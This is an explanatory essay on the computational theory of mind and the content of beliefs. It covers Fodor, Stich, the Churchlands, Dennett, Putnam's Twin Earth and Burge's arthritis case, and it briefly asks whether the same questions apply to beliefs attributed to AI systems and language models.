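# Syntax, computation and the content of beliefs, in minds and in AI systems

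## Beliefs, symbols and the two questions at issue

A belief is a mental state that can be true or false of the world. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather, and it is true if it is raining. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality" (the term has nothing to do with doing things on purpose). They have found it hard to fit into a physical world, since a patch of brain tissue does not seem to be about anything just because of its physical properties. The computational theory of mind, which had a central role in cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s, made the difficulty more acute. According to this theory, thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, and how they are manipulated depends only on their form. This raises two questions. Can the form of the symbols also determine what they are about? And does a science of the mind need to mention what they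 are about? Jerry Fodor, Stephen Stich, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Daniel Dennett gave very different answers. The same questions now arise about AI systems, which people routinely describe as believing or knowing things.

### Why Mary went to the refrigerator

Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some in there. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, and most of the debate's vocabulary applies to it.

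Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator. The words after "that" give the intentional content of her belief, which is true if there is juice there and false if there isn't. Her desire to drink some juice also has a content, and drinking some would fulfil it. Content alone does not identify a mental state, because Mary may believe that the juice has run out while her brother only fears that it has. So philosophers speak of propositional attitudes, states made up of an attitude (believing, wanting, fearing) and a content.

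If Mary and her brother both believe that there is juice in the refrigerator, there are two particular states of the same kind, one in each head. The states are two tokens of one type. Printed symbols can also be tokens of one type, as when the word "juice" occurs twice on a page. Much of the dispute is about what makes two tokens count as the same type. It could be their shape, their causes and effects, or their content.

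Philosophers call the practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires folk psychology. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, set out some of its rough laws. According to one, if a person desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring it about that *q*, then barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies she brings it about that *q*. With "I drink orange juice" for *p* and "I go to the refrigerator" for *q*, the law accounts for Mary's walk. Churchland compared such laws with those of physics. A law of motion uses numbers to relate a body's mass, the force on it and its acceleration, while the laws of folk psychology use propositions to relate attitudes. The law about desire and belief applies only if the same *p* appears in both, which is the immediate reason for thinking that content helps explain what people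 do.

### An inference by shape alone

Another of Churchland's laws is about reasoning: a person who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. A machine can make the same transition with no grasp of the subject. Suppose its memory holds two strings of characters:

1. `blick`
2. `blick @ dax`

The machine follows a single rule. Find a string that contains `@`. Compare the characters to the left of the `@`, one at a time, with each of the other strings in memory. If one of them matches exactly, copy whatever stands to the right of the `@` into memory as a new string. Here the left part of string 2 matches string 1, so the machine adds:

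3. `dax`

The rule doesn't refer to meaning. But if `blick` means that it is raining, `dax` means that the street is wet, and `@` means "if … then", the machine has carried out modus ponens, the inference from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*". Whenever the two original strings are true on this reading, the new one is true as well, and this holds whatever sentences replace `blick` and `dax`. The technique is to specify rules by form and choose them so that, on the intended reading, they lead from truths to truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* traces it to Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879.

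The reading came from outside the machine, though. If `blick` instead means that a certain number is divisible by four and `dax` means that it is even, the machine runs exactly as before. Even `@` has more than one workable reading, since it could also mean "and". Reading it as "or" would make the rule unreliable, because "it is raining or the street is wet" is true whenever it is raining, even if an awning keeps the street dry. More rules would narrow the options for `@`, but it is disputed whether any number of rules could do the same for `blick`, so that it had to be about rain and not about arithmetic.

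### The language of thought and the belief box

Fodor proposed in 1975 that human thinking works in roughly this way, using an inner code with its own words and sentences, called the language of thought or "Mentalese". An inner word for whales and an inner word for mammals combine into an inner sentence that means that whales are mammals. The proposal is appealing partly because a finite stock of inner words can yield unlimited thoughts. It also explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, since both sentences are made of the same parts.

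An inner sentence might be the object of a belief, a desire, or neither. The usual shorthand, which goes back to Stephen Schiffer in 1981, is to say that a believed sentence is in the "belief box". Nobody thinks there is a box. The phrase stands for a functional role: the sentence serves as a premise in reasoning, combines with desires to produce action, and so on. The theory then takes this form:

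> A person believes that *p* if and only if some inner sentence S is in her belief box, and S means that *p*.

We could learn what is in the box from facts about processing. But S must also mean that *p*, and the box does not help explain why it does.

In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich (1983) considered what it would take for sentences in the head to be beliefs. He imagined a tiny screen in the skull covered with English sentences. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, it would have nothing to do with what its owner believes. If it kept an accurate, constantly updated record of his beliefs, but a surgeon could remove it without affecting his thought or behaviour, the sentences would be a mere by-product. They become serious candidates for beliefs once they play a causal role in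 his thinking, for instance if an "inference device" scans "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian" and writes "Sven loves pasta". One could test this by covering up a premise and seeing whether the conclusion still appears.

Dennett objected that we can often usefully attribute a belief to a system that contains no inner sentence expressing it. He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps an opponent predict the program's play, yet nothing in the program means "I should get my queen out early". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered by separating the symbols a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. A rule can be built into the way a system runs, and the theory requires a token of the rule only where consulting it is a step in the processing. This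 answer preserves the theory, but it means that much of what we ordinarily call belief may lie outside the belief box.

### The formality condition

Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980, reprinted in John Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*) states the restriction that makes a mind resemble the string machine. Under this restriction, the formality condition, mental processes have access only to the formal properties of inner representations. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. Fodor admitted that he could not complete this list of semantic properties, and that the notion of formality would have to stay "intuitive and metaphoric". Formal operations apply to symbols because of something like the symbols' shapes.

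The condition is vague, but it implies that two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if the inner symbols differ in form. Fodor used Oedipus to show why this is attractive. Jocasta is Oedipus's mother, so in one sense wanting to marry Jocasta is wanting to marry his mother. But he courts her if the expression in his head is "Jocasta", and behaves quite differently if it is "my Mum". A difference in form can produce that difference in behaviour, and it is hard to see what else inside him could. The condition also rules out a psychology of knowledge, though not one of belief, because nobody can know what is false, so knowledge involves truth, which is a semantic property.

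Fodor's examples from AI are more direct. Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s appeared to stack blocks, report their positions and discuss its plans in something like English, but there were no blocks. The programmer had set the memory to the states it would have had if the blocks were real, so all the program's "beliefs" were false, and their falsity made no difference to the processing. Another machine, asked a baseball question, types that Robin Roberts won 28 games. A programmer may read this as a statement about Roberts, but Fodor pointed out that the reading has no effect on the computation.

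The formality condition is orthodoxy, but it has critics. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Michael Rescorla, who wrote the Stanford entry on the computational theory, called the idea that computation is sensitive to syntax but not semantics an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* also describes semantic accounts of computation, which identify a system's computational states by what they represent. On these accounts, a system without representations does not compute. The rule about `@` still predicts every step of the string machine, but both points cast doubt on whether that kind of description is the right one for a mind.

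### Does form fix content, and does explanation need it?

Two questions here are easily confused, though answering one leaves the other open. The question about content is whether the formal facts about a thinker's inner states settle what those states are about. The question about explanation is whether an account of why people behave as they do must mention what their states are about.

The literal shape of an inscription is plainly not enough to determine the content of a belief. Stich imagined a German speaker, Otto, whose inner screen shows "It's raining" whenever it starts to snow around him. The screen also shows "Rain is white", and when Otto voices the first belief he says "Es schneit". Otto believes that it is snowing, whatever the inscription looks like. We could say that "raining" is the word for snowing in Otto's code, but something would still have to determine that this is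 the right code. A code in this sense is only a mapping from sentences to inscriptions, and there is another mapping on which the same inscription means that it's sleeting.

One answer is that causal role fixes content, so Otto's inscription is about snow because of what causes it and what it causes. Fodor held that content depends on the thinker's links to the world as well as on form. If Misha and Sam each think "I'm ill", they think the same words, but Misha's thought can be true while Sam's is false. He suggested that a thought is about Robin Roberts because of how the thinker and Roberts are causally situated. Dennett held that content depends on interpretation. On his view, crediting a system with beliefs means adopting a stance that is useful for predicting its behaviour, and if two conflicting interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, no further fact determines which is correct.

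People divide differently on the question about explanation. Fodor thought that psychology needs content even though the mechanism is formal, because the formal processes implement the patterns that folk psychology describes. Stich thought that psychology can drop content and use form alone.

Stich claimed that science can do without content. Readers sometimes mistakenly take him to have claimed that syntax produces content, so that the right inner formulas are enough for a state to be about something. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* ends with three theses that make his position explicit. First, sorting inner sentences by narrow causal role (their actual and possible links to stimuli, to one another and to behaviour) does not match what we ordinarily mean by belief. Second, sorting them by content gives a good first approximation to what we mean. Third, beliefs in that ordinary sense have no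 role to play in a mature cognitive science. The argument relies on form not fixing content, because if it did, a psychology of form would also capture content.

Both positions have an obvious weakness. Critics of Fodor say that if form does all the causing, content is "just along for the ride", in the phrase used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Content would then be like a car's shadow, which moves down the road in a regular way even though its position now does not cause its next position. Against Stich, Tyler Burge argues that the science of perception classifies perceptual states by the shapes, sizes and colours in the environment that they represent, and he finds hardly any purely formal description in it. That seems to be evidence about current practice, while Stich's thesis was about what a mature science will look like, so both can be right.

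The Churchlands went further than Stich and held that beliefs do not exist. This is eliminativism in the strict sense, though some writers also apply the word to Stich's position. Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology is an empirical theory, probably a radically false one, which neuroscience will replace. In his view, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, and it has hardly improved since Sophocles. He added that people now use it to explain fewer things than they did when they attributed moods to the wind and the sea. He conceded that these failures do not yet show the theory to be false, and its failure to explain sleep seems a weak reason to doubt everyday claims such as that Mary wanted juice.

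Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, broke the eliminativist case into four claims: "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory; that theory is seriously mistaken; a mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs and desires; and beliefs and desires do not exist. They found few explicit arguments from the third claim to the fourth. They also noted that on some readings of the term, "folk psychology" makes no claims and so cannot make false ones.

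### What changes when the system is an AI

An AI system running on a digital computer satisfies the formality condition by construction. In a neural network, each unit's activity depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, and this calculation is the same whatever the numbers stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers who model the mind with neural networks accept a general version of the condition, that computation is insensitive to semantic properties, though many deny that networks contain anything like sentences.

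Philosophers can only suppose that they have a complete formal description of a brain, but anyone who has a network's weights can record every number, change one and run the system again. This makes it possible to carry out Stich's test of covering up a premise as an experiment. The recordings do not directly reveal the contents of a belief box, because the numbers are not divided into symbols. An experimenter who finds a pattern that appears whenever the input mentions rain is in much the same position as someone reading Otto's screen.

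Fodor's verdict on the baseball machine also does not automatically apply to language models. The only connection he allowed between that machine and Roberts was the programmer's reading of the output. A language model has learned from text about baseball, some of it written by people who watched the games, so it has some kind of causal connection to the sport. Whether this is the right kind depends on what determines content, which the formality condition does not specify.

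Saying that "the system believes that *p*" may help explain a network's behavior in practice, even though the full record of its arithmetic determines its output (apart from any random choice built into the procedure). Nobody predicts a large model by doing that arithmetic by hand. People who say that a model believes a file is missing expect it to search for the file, warn the user and stop trying to open it, even in situations they have never tested. Those expectations may fail more often with a machine than with Mary.

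## Mrs. T: is a stored sentence enough for a belief?

Expectations like these can fail with a person too. As a young woman, Mrs. T followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still recounted it and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differs from the House, then who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death she could not say what an assassination is, what dying is, or whether she herself had died. But when someone asked whether she remembered what had happened to McKinley, she replied, "Oh, yes. He was assassinated."

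Stich told this story in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, another chapter of his 1983 book. Mrs. T had worked for his family when he was a child. He simplified her history by supposing that the disease erased her memories without affecting her other faculties. Then he asked people whether, at the end, she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Almost everyone said no. He gave no numbers, but it is easy to agree that someone with no grasp of the difference between life and death can't believe this.

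According to the language of thought theory, her inner sentence is still in the belief box, and it still makes her say the right words. If she has lost the belief, the sentence must have lost its meaning, even though the disease did not change the sentence itself.

### Why the narrow causal account makes her a believer

Stich argued against the narrow causal account, on which two inner sentences belong to the same type if and only if they have the same or similar potential links to stimuli, other inner states and behaviour.

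The word "potential" is important. Suppose you have inferred that Socrates was mortal from two stored sentences, "All men are mortal" and "Socrates was a man". Otto has also stored "All men are mortal", but he has never heard of Socrates, so he hasn't drawn that conclusion. It would be odd to say that you and Otto therefore have different beliefs about men. On the narrow causal account, you have the same belief, because Otto would draw the conclusion if he had the other premise.

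For Mrs. T, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before her illness, her inner sentence "McKinley was assassinated" had the same potential interactions as ours, so it was of the same type.
2. The illness erased most of her other sentences. It left this one in place and did not damage the mechanisms that draw inferences.
3. If someone put the lost sentences back, this one would interact with them as it used to. With "Anyone who is assassinated is dead", for example, it would yield "McKinley is dead".
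4. Its potential interactions are therefore unchanged, and it is still of the same type as ours.
5. Having a sentence of that type in the belief box is what makes us believe that McKinley was assassinated. So she believes it too.

Something in Mrs. T has stayed the same. Stich imagined telling her that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio, and supposed she would conclude that McKinley is buried in Ohio. The narrow causal account easily explains this inference, but the problem is that it also implies she believes McKinley was assassinated.

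A second case involves no illness. By a strange accident Paul, a contemporary of ours, acquires a single sentence from a science of the far future: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." He has none of the surrounding theory. But the sentence would interact with the rest of the theory if he had it, so on the narrow causal account he shares a belief with the scientists. Most of us would hesitate to call it a belief at all. A more familiar example was Stich's eight-year-old son, who could assert that E = mc². Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he would express in the same words after another decade or two of interest in science. The boy had to learn more physics to share a physicist's belief, but his inner sentence did not have to change.

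The account also separates beliefs that we ordinarily count as the same. A colour-blind person cannot see the figure 8 in a certain test for colour blindness, so the causal paths that could lead her to believe there is an 8 on the sheet differ from other people's. Yet if she and a friend both hear that there is an 8 on a sheet neither can see, we would say they have formed the same belief. Counting similar causal roles as the same would handle this case, but Stich replied with the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If someone tells her and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we would normally say that both come to believe it, although the potential causes of their beliefs differ greatly.

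Differences in reasoning raise the same problem. In an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, subjects saw four half-masked cards and had to say which masks they needed to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct answer is the card with a visible circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right. Many subjects instead chose the two cards with visible circles. The subjects surely understood the instructions the same way, but they drew different conclusions from them, so the account implies that their beliefs about the task differed from the start.

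### Conceptual role semantics and its dilemma

Perhaps Mrs. T's sentence lost its meaning because she no longer had the related sentences about death, murder and presidents. Some versions of conceptual role semantics imply this. Conceptual role semantics is the main positive theory on which a state's role in thinking fixes what the state is about, and Ned Block, Gilbert Harman and Brian Loar defended versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* traces a similar idea to Wilfrid Sellars, on which something in Jones's head means that broccoli causes erysipelas (a skin infection) if it plays about the same inferential role for him as the sentence "Broccoli causes erysipelas" plays for us.

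The theory works best for logical words. If a person moves from "*p* # *q*" to each of *p* and *q*, and from the two together back to "*p* # *q*", it is hard to see what `#` could mean except "and". Loar wanted a definition that would cover every belief, and Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, explains his method. Write down a theory of how stimuli cause beliefs, how beliefs and desires cause one another, and how they cause movement. The theory will at first mention propositions, such as the proposition that it is raining. But each proposition *p* serves only to mark one position in the causal network, which we can call F(*p*). That gives a definition:

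> A person believes that *p* if and only if she is in some physical state that has the role F(*p*).

Loar could then replace the propositions with purely formal expressions, and the theory would still pick out the same states. If this worked, it would explain what beliefs are about without taking aboutness for granted.

The hard part is deciding which causal links belong to a role. *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block 1996) distinguishes two answers. According to holism about content, a belief's place in a whole web of beliefs determines its content. According to molecularism, a small part of the web determines it, and people with very different theories can share that part. For instance, "chase" might just mean "try to catch".

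If every link counts, it becomes almost impossible for two people to share a belief. Suppose you think that McKinley is buried in Ohio and your neighbour thinks that he is buried in New York. You will draw different conclusions from "McKinley was assassinated", so your sentences will have different roles and different contents, and you could not even agree that he was assassinated. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), Fodor rejected holism partly because it threatened psychological laws and partly because he thought it led to relativism. For example, a psychological law about everyone who believes that the building is on fire is of little use if only one person can have that belief.

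If only some links count, we need a principle for choosing them. The step from "assassinated" to "dead" seems to be part of the meaning, and the step to "buried in Ohio" does not. W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which makes it hard to explain the difference by saying that the step to "dead" is true by definition. Even with "assassinated", people disagree about whether the killing needs a political motive or a prominent victim, yet they seem to be talking about the same thing.

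One way out is to stop asking for sameness of content and settle for similarity. Stich did this in his own account of belief.

### Stich's own analysis: a comparison with the speaker

*A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the book, analyses what we are doing when we say that someone believes something. On Stich's view, when a speaker says "Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated," the words after "that" are a bit of play-acting, since the speaker utters them without asserting them. If the speaker had uttered them sincerely, with the usual sort of cause, one of the speaker's own belief states would have been centrally responsible. The speaker is saying that Mrs. T is in a state similar to that one.

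Stich described three main ways in which the two states can be similar, without claiming that the list was complete. They have similar causal patterns if they interact in similar ways with stimuli, other states and behaviour. This is the only kind of similarity that counts on the narrow causal account. They have what Stich called ideological similarity if they occur among similar beliefs. They are similar in reference if the words the two people would use to express them stand for the same things, and what those words stand for can depend on the world around the thinker.

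The context determines how much each kind of similarity matters. In the original conversation, we are struck by how few related beliefs Mrs. T has left, so we deny that she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Stich then imagines her in a gruesome experiment. She sees someone she cares for apparently receiving painful electric shocks, and learns that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated and a green button will stop them if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It is very hard to explain why without saying that she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Here we are interested in her reasoning, which is normal, and her missing beliefs about death hardly matter.

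Alice, a child who can repeat Einstein's formula but knows no physics, is a similar case. If quiz-show producers want a question she will get wrong, one of them may sensibly object to a question about the formula because she knows that E = mc². But if she has to use the formula to solve a problem, we would say she doesn't really believe it.

The analysis also explains why nobody can say on which day Mrs. T lost her belief. Her state gradually became less like ours, just as a series of objects can become less and less like a couch. Critics might object that some belief reports are so exact that changing one word can make them false. Stich answered that claims of similarity can be exact too. A casual gallery visitor may call two portraits similar even if only one sitter wears earrings, but an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not call them similar if the forger had left out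 the earrings.

The comparison also depends on who is speaking. Someone as forgetful as Mrs. T, if he could make the report at all, would be comparing her with himself, a person much like her, so he could truly say what the rest of us would deny. This may accurately describe how we talk, but it is awkward for a term in a scientific law to depend on the speaker in this way.

### Has the sentence's role really stayed the same?

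Stich's argument against the narrow causal account depends on the claim that the illness did not change the role of Mrs. T's sentence. Whether that is true depends on how she used to infer "McKinley is dead" from "McKinley was assassinated". She may have had a stored premise, "Anyone who is assassinated is dead". Erasing that premise leaves the potential of "McKinley was assassinated" unchanged. But she may instead have had a built-in rule that took her straight from "assassinated" to "dead". Since she can no longer make that step, she has lost the rule, and the role of her sentence has changed. The narrow causal account could then be consistent with everyone else's view that she no longer has the belief.

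Stich excluded this possibility by stipulating that she lost only memories. He was entitled to do so, but it means that whatever tied "assassinated" to "dead" was a stored sentence. The inferences she can still make, such as the one about Ohio, depend only on general rules of logic. Aydede argues that such rules cannot distinguish one inner sentence from another. Her sentence leads to *q* given the premise "If McKinley was assassinated, then *q*", but "Socrates was a dachshund" also leads to *q* given "If Socrates was a dachshund, then *q*". If we count every inference that a sentence would support with some further premise, every sentence is linked to all the others. Aydede thinks that a sentence has a distinctive role only if there are also specific transitions, such as the one from "x is a bachelor" to "x is unmarried".

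This objection weakens the third step of the argument about Mrs. T, in which we imagine putting back the sentences she had in her prime. We could instead give her "Anyone who is assassinated is a duke", and she would conclude that McKinley is a duke. Nothing about the surviving sentence makes one set of additions more appropriate than the other. The surviving sentence still makes her say "assassinated" when someone asks about McKinley, but a person can also answer a question with words she has memorised in a language she doesn't understand.

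So the narrow causal account may not imply that Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated. This doesn't help its defenders, because the account may be too weak to determine which belief she has. Aydede raises the same objection to Stich's own proposal for psychology, which sorts inner states by the same narrow causal criteria.

### Are these facts about beliefs or about reports?

Aydede also complains that Stich confuses beliefs with reports of beliefs, and he credits Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) and Michael Devitt (1996) with the same criticism. Mrs. T is the same when she answers questions as when she runs to the red button, and only our willingness to say "she believes it" changes. The sentence "The shop is nearby" may be true for a driver and false for someone on crutches, although the shop is 900 metres away in both cases. In the same way, belief reports could vary with context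 even if beliefs had definite contents.

Stich would not accept the comparison. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* he denied that our ordinary notion of belief includes such a thing as "the content" of a belief. When philosophers asked him what the content of Mrs. T's belief was, he answered that the question made no sense until someone defined "content". If he was right, nothing about a belief corresponds to the 900 metres. But people's intuitions about when to say "believes" cannot show that he was right, because we would expect the same intuitions if beliefs had definite contents and we reported them loosely. Stich admitted that he would be very uncomfortable resting his case on such intuitions, partly because small changes in the question can reverse them.

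His opponents still have to say what fixes the definite content. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor reconstructed the usual argument for holism in three steps: some of a belief's connections with other beliefs help determine its content, there is no principled way to separate those that do from those that don't, and therefore they all do. Mrs. T's case supports at most the first step, and Aydede says much the same about Stich's examples. Fodor himself denied that any of these connections help determine content. He held that an inner word gets its content from its causal relation to things in the world, a view that Jacob calls informational atomism. In *Reference and Naturalism*, Bilgrami (1998) challenged Fodor to see how well he could get along without holism.

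On Fodor's theory, Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated if her inner word "assassinated" still has the right causal relation to assassinations, even though she doesn't know that he is dead. If the word has lost that relation, she has lost the belief, but her ignorance about death is not in itself the reason. The theory would have to settle whether the relation still holds for a woman who could watch an assassination and have no idea what she had seen, which is hard to do.

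## Identical twins on different planets: does content depend on the world outside?

If an inner word gets its content from its causal relation to things in the world, two people who are exactly alike inside could think about different things because their surroundings differ. The best-known example comes from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), in which Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth, down to people who speak English. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water", but it is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ.

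In 1750, nobody on Earth or Twin Earth knew the chemical makeup of the liquid they called "water". Suppose that Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth, had a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam claimed that Oscar's word "water" still applied only to H₂O and his counterpart's only to XYZ. He argued that when we point to a glass and say "this is water", we mean that something is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff we usually call "water". Scientists may take a long time to find out which things are. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid in its lakes "water", he would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

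Putnam also gave an example that doesn't involve a second planet. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches.

Putnam assumed that Oscar and his counterpart were in the same psychological state, and argued that this state does not determine what their words apply to. Other philosophers have concluded that such twins also differ in their beliefs. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011, first published in 1991), Stich imagined a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself on a distant planet. Both say "Eisenhower played golf". Stich's belief is about the man whose hand he almost shook during the 1956 presidential campaign, and his duplicate's belief is about a different statesman. If only one of the two statesmen played golf, one belief is true and the other is false.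 Stich's example also avoids a quibble about Putnam's, that nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact physical duplicate of Oscar because human bodies contain a lot of water.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In these cases the twins live among different liquids or different people. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that a difference in language is enough for the twins' beliefs to differ in content. His example has three steps.

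A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is more painful in his wrists than in his ankles. He tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

Second, suppose we keep the man's physical history the same, so that he feels the same pains and hears the same words at the same times. But in this case, the doctors and dictionaries around him also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

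Third, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis in that community, and the man has had no other way to learn the concept. So he has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

The man's readiness to accept the doctor's correction suggests that he meant by "arthritis" what other people mean by it, even though he was partly wrong about what that is. If he had his own notion of the disease, the same in both communities, he would have no reason to give in, because he could answer that he had been using the word in his own way. If Burge is right, people can think about arthritis by relying on a community that knows more than they do. It is an open question whether a language model can do the same.

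Burge's conclusion goes further than Putnam's. According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind*, Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head suggests that only the outside world distinguishes the twins. Burge holds that the twins' thoughts themselves differ. The thoughts are in the head, but which thoughts they are depends partly on the world outside it.

### Stich's autonomy argument

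Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, used cases of this kind to argue that a large class of ordinary beliefs has no place in scientific psychology. The argument relies on supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The image on a printed page supervenes on the arrangement of ink, because you cannot change the image without moving some ink. The price of the page does not supervene on the ink, since a perfect copy of a rare print may sell for much less than the original.

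The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A psychology that explains behaviour may use only properties that supervene on a person's current, internal, physical state. Physical duplicates therefore share all of these properties.
2. If one person's belief is true and another person's belief is false, they do not have the same belief.
3. Physical duplicates can have corresponding beliefs of which one is true and the other is false.
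4. So physical duplicates can differ in what they believe.
5. So beliefs of this sort, as we ordinarily classify them, have no place in a psychology that explains behaviour.

Stich called the first premise the principle of psychological autonomy. To see its appeal, suppose that Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, or he may merely believe it because he heard it from someone who was guessing. He writes the same answer either way, so his belief explains what he does, and whatever makes it knowledge adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a man who remembers seeing the Watergate hearings on television will tell the same stories as a duplicate built years later, who only seems to remember them. Stich had yet to find a psychologist who did not think the principle obviously true, although some of them also explained people's actions by their beliefs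 and desires.

He supported the third premise with four kinds of case. In the first, Stich believes he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. A newly made replica of him also believes he has tasted one, but the replica has never tasted any wine. In the second, someone freezes Stich, ships him to Iceland and thaws him out a century or two later. He still believes it is the twentieth century and there are strawberry farms nearby, and both beliefs are now false. The third concerns a belief about a person with a namesake on another planet, as with Eisenhower. In the fourth, an ancestor of Stich's hears in 1700 that lizards dissolve in water, and believes it. His belief is false, but his duplicate on Twin Earth hears the same words and forms a true belief, because some lizards there dissolve in XYZ.

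The second premise is weaker than it looks. If Jones and Smith each believe "I will win the next presidential election", we can say that they have the same belief or different ones. Stich admitted in an appendix that intuition does not settle this. He restricted his argument to theories that treat believing as a relation to something, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. Critics who reject such theories can say that Stich and his replica believe the same thing about themselves when each thinks "I have tasted this wine". It is harder to say that the twins believe the same thing about Eisenhower, because their beliefs are about different men.

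Stich's argument applies to almost all beliefs about oneself, and to many about other people, places, times and substances. A psychology of belief and desire that left these beliefs out would explain rather little of what people do. Stich did not, however, claim to have shown that there are no psychological laws about belief.

A natural reply is to treat these beliefs as we treated knowledge. The belief about Eisenhower could consist of a purely inner belief, which the duplicates share, and a relation to a particular man. Stich was willing to grant that there is some inner component, but he doubted that it would be a belief. If it doesn't determine which man it is about, it has no truth value and doesn't represent anything, and he thought this was more than enough reason to call it something else.

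### Fodor's methodological solipsism

Fodor reached a similar position in 1980 by a different route. Putnam had introduced the term "methodological solipsism" for the assumption that no psychological state, in the proper sense, presupposes the existence of anyone or anything other than the person who is in it. On this assumption, ordinary jealousy is not a psychological state, because you cannot be jealous of someone who does not exist. To make it one, you would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations. Putnam thought psychology based on this assumption had failed for three centuries, and that this was strong evidence against it.

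Fodor adopted methodological solipsism as a research strategy. Oscar and his twin have inner symbols of the same form, so under Fodor's formality condition their minds go through the same steps, and a theory of those steps doesn't need to distinguish H₂O from XYZ. This supports a claim very close to Stich's first premise, at least for the part of psychology that describes mental processes.

But Fodor did not want to give up content. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he conceded that science cannot classify beliefs the way common sense does. He used a general argument about science to defend the rule that psychology should ignore a person's surroundings when classifying beliefs, and he looked for a kind of content that the twins would share.

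### Must psychology ignore the surroundings?

Fodor argued that scientists classify things by their causal powers. In his example, every particle in the universe is an H-particle while a certain dime of his is heads up, and a T-particle while it is tails up. Fodor can change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime, but this doesn't change the particles' causal powers, so it would be absurd for physicists to use these categories. He thought psychologists would make the same mistake if they put Oscar's thoughts and his twin's in different categories.

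Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, argued that this misidentifies what is wrong with H-particles, which is that the category explains nothing new. There is no general rule against categories that mention history or surroundings. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, and if animals just like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Egan also described two identical answering machines that produce the same sounds. One belongs to a single person and says "I love you", and the other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and says "Isle of View". Linguists would count these as two different messages.

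Burge had accepted that causes act locally and that XYZ affects the twin's mind only through the body. But he argued that a scientist may still classify their effects partly by reference to what is further away. Kitcher, in *Narrow taxonomy and wide functionalism* (1985), similarly argued that Stich and Fodor held psychology to standards of classification that other sciences routinely ignore.

So the first premise does not hold in every science. It might still hold in psychology, but in 1986 Burge used David Marr's theory of vision to argue that it does not. The visual system has to work out the shapes of solid objects from flat images, and different objects can produce the same image. According to Marr, the system therefore relies on built-in assumptions about the world. One is that if the movement of a set of points has exactly one interpretation as a rigid body moving in space, that interpretation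 is correct. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the structure of a rigid body. In a world where most things are rigid, the assumption usually gives the right answer.

Burge argued that Marr's theory classifies some visual states by what they represent, and that what they represent depends on what normally causes them. His example is a world with different objects or different laws of optics, where something else regularly causes exactly the same activity in a person's eyes and brain. Her visual states would represent that other thing, so the theory would classify them differently from ours, although she was physically just like us. Francescotti lists Kitcher and Robert Van Gulick among the other philosophers who have used Marr's theory in this way.

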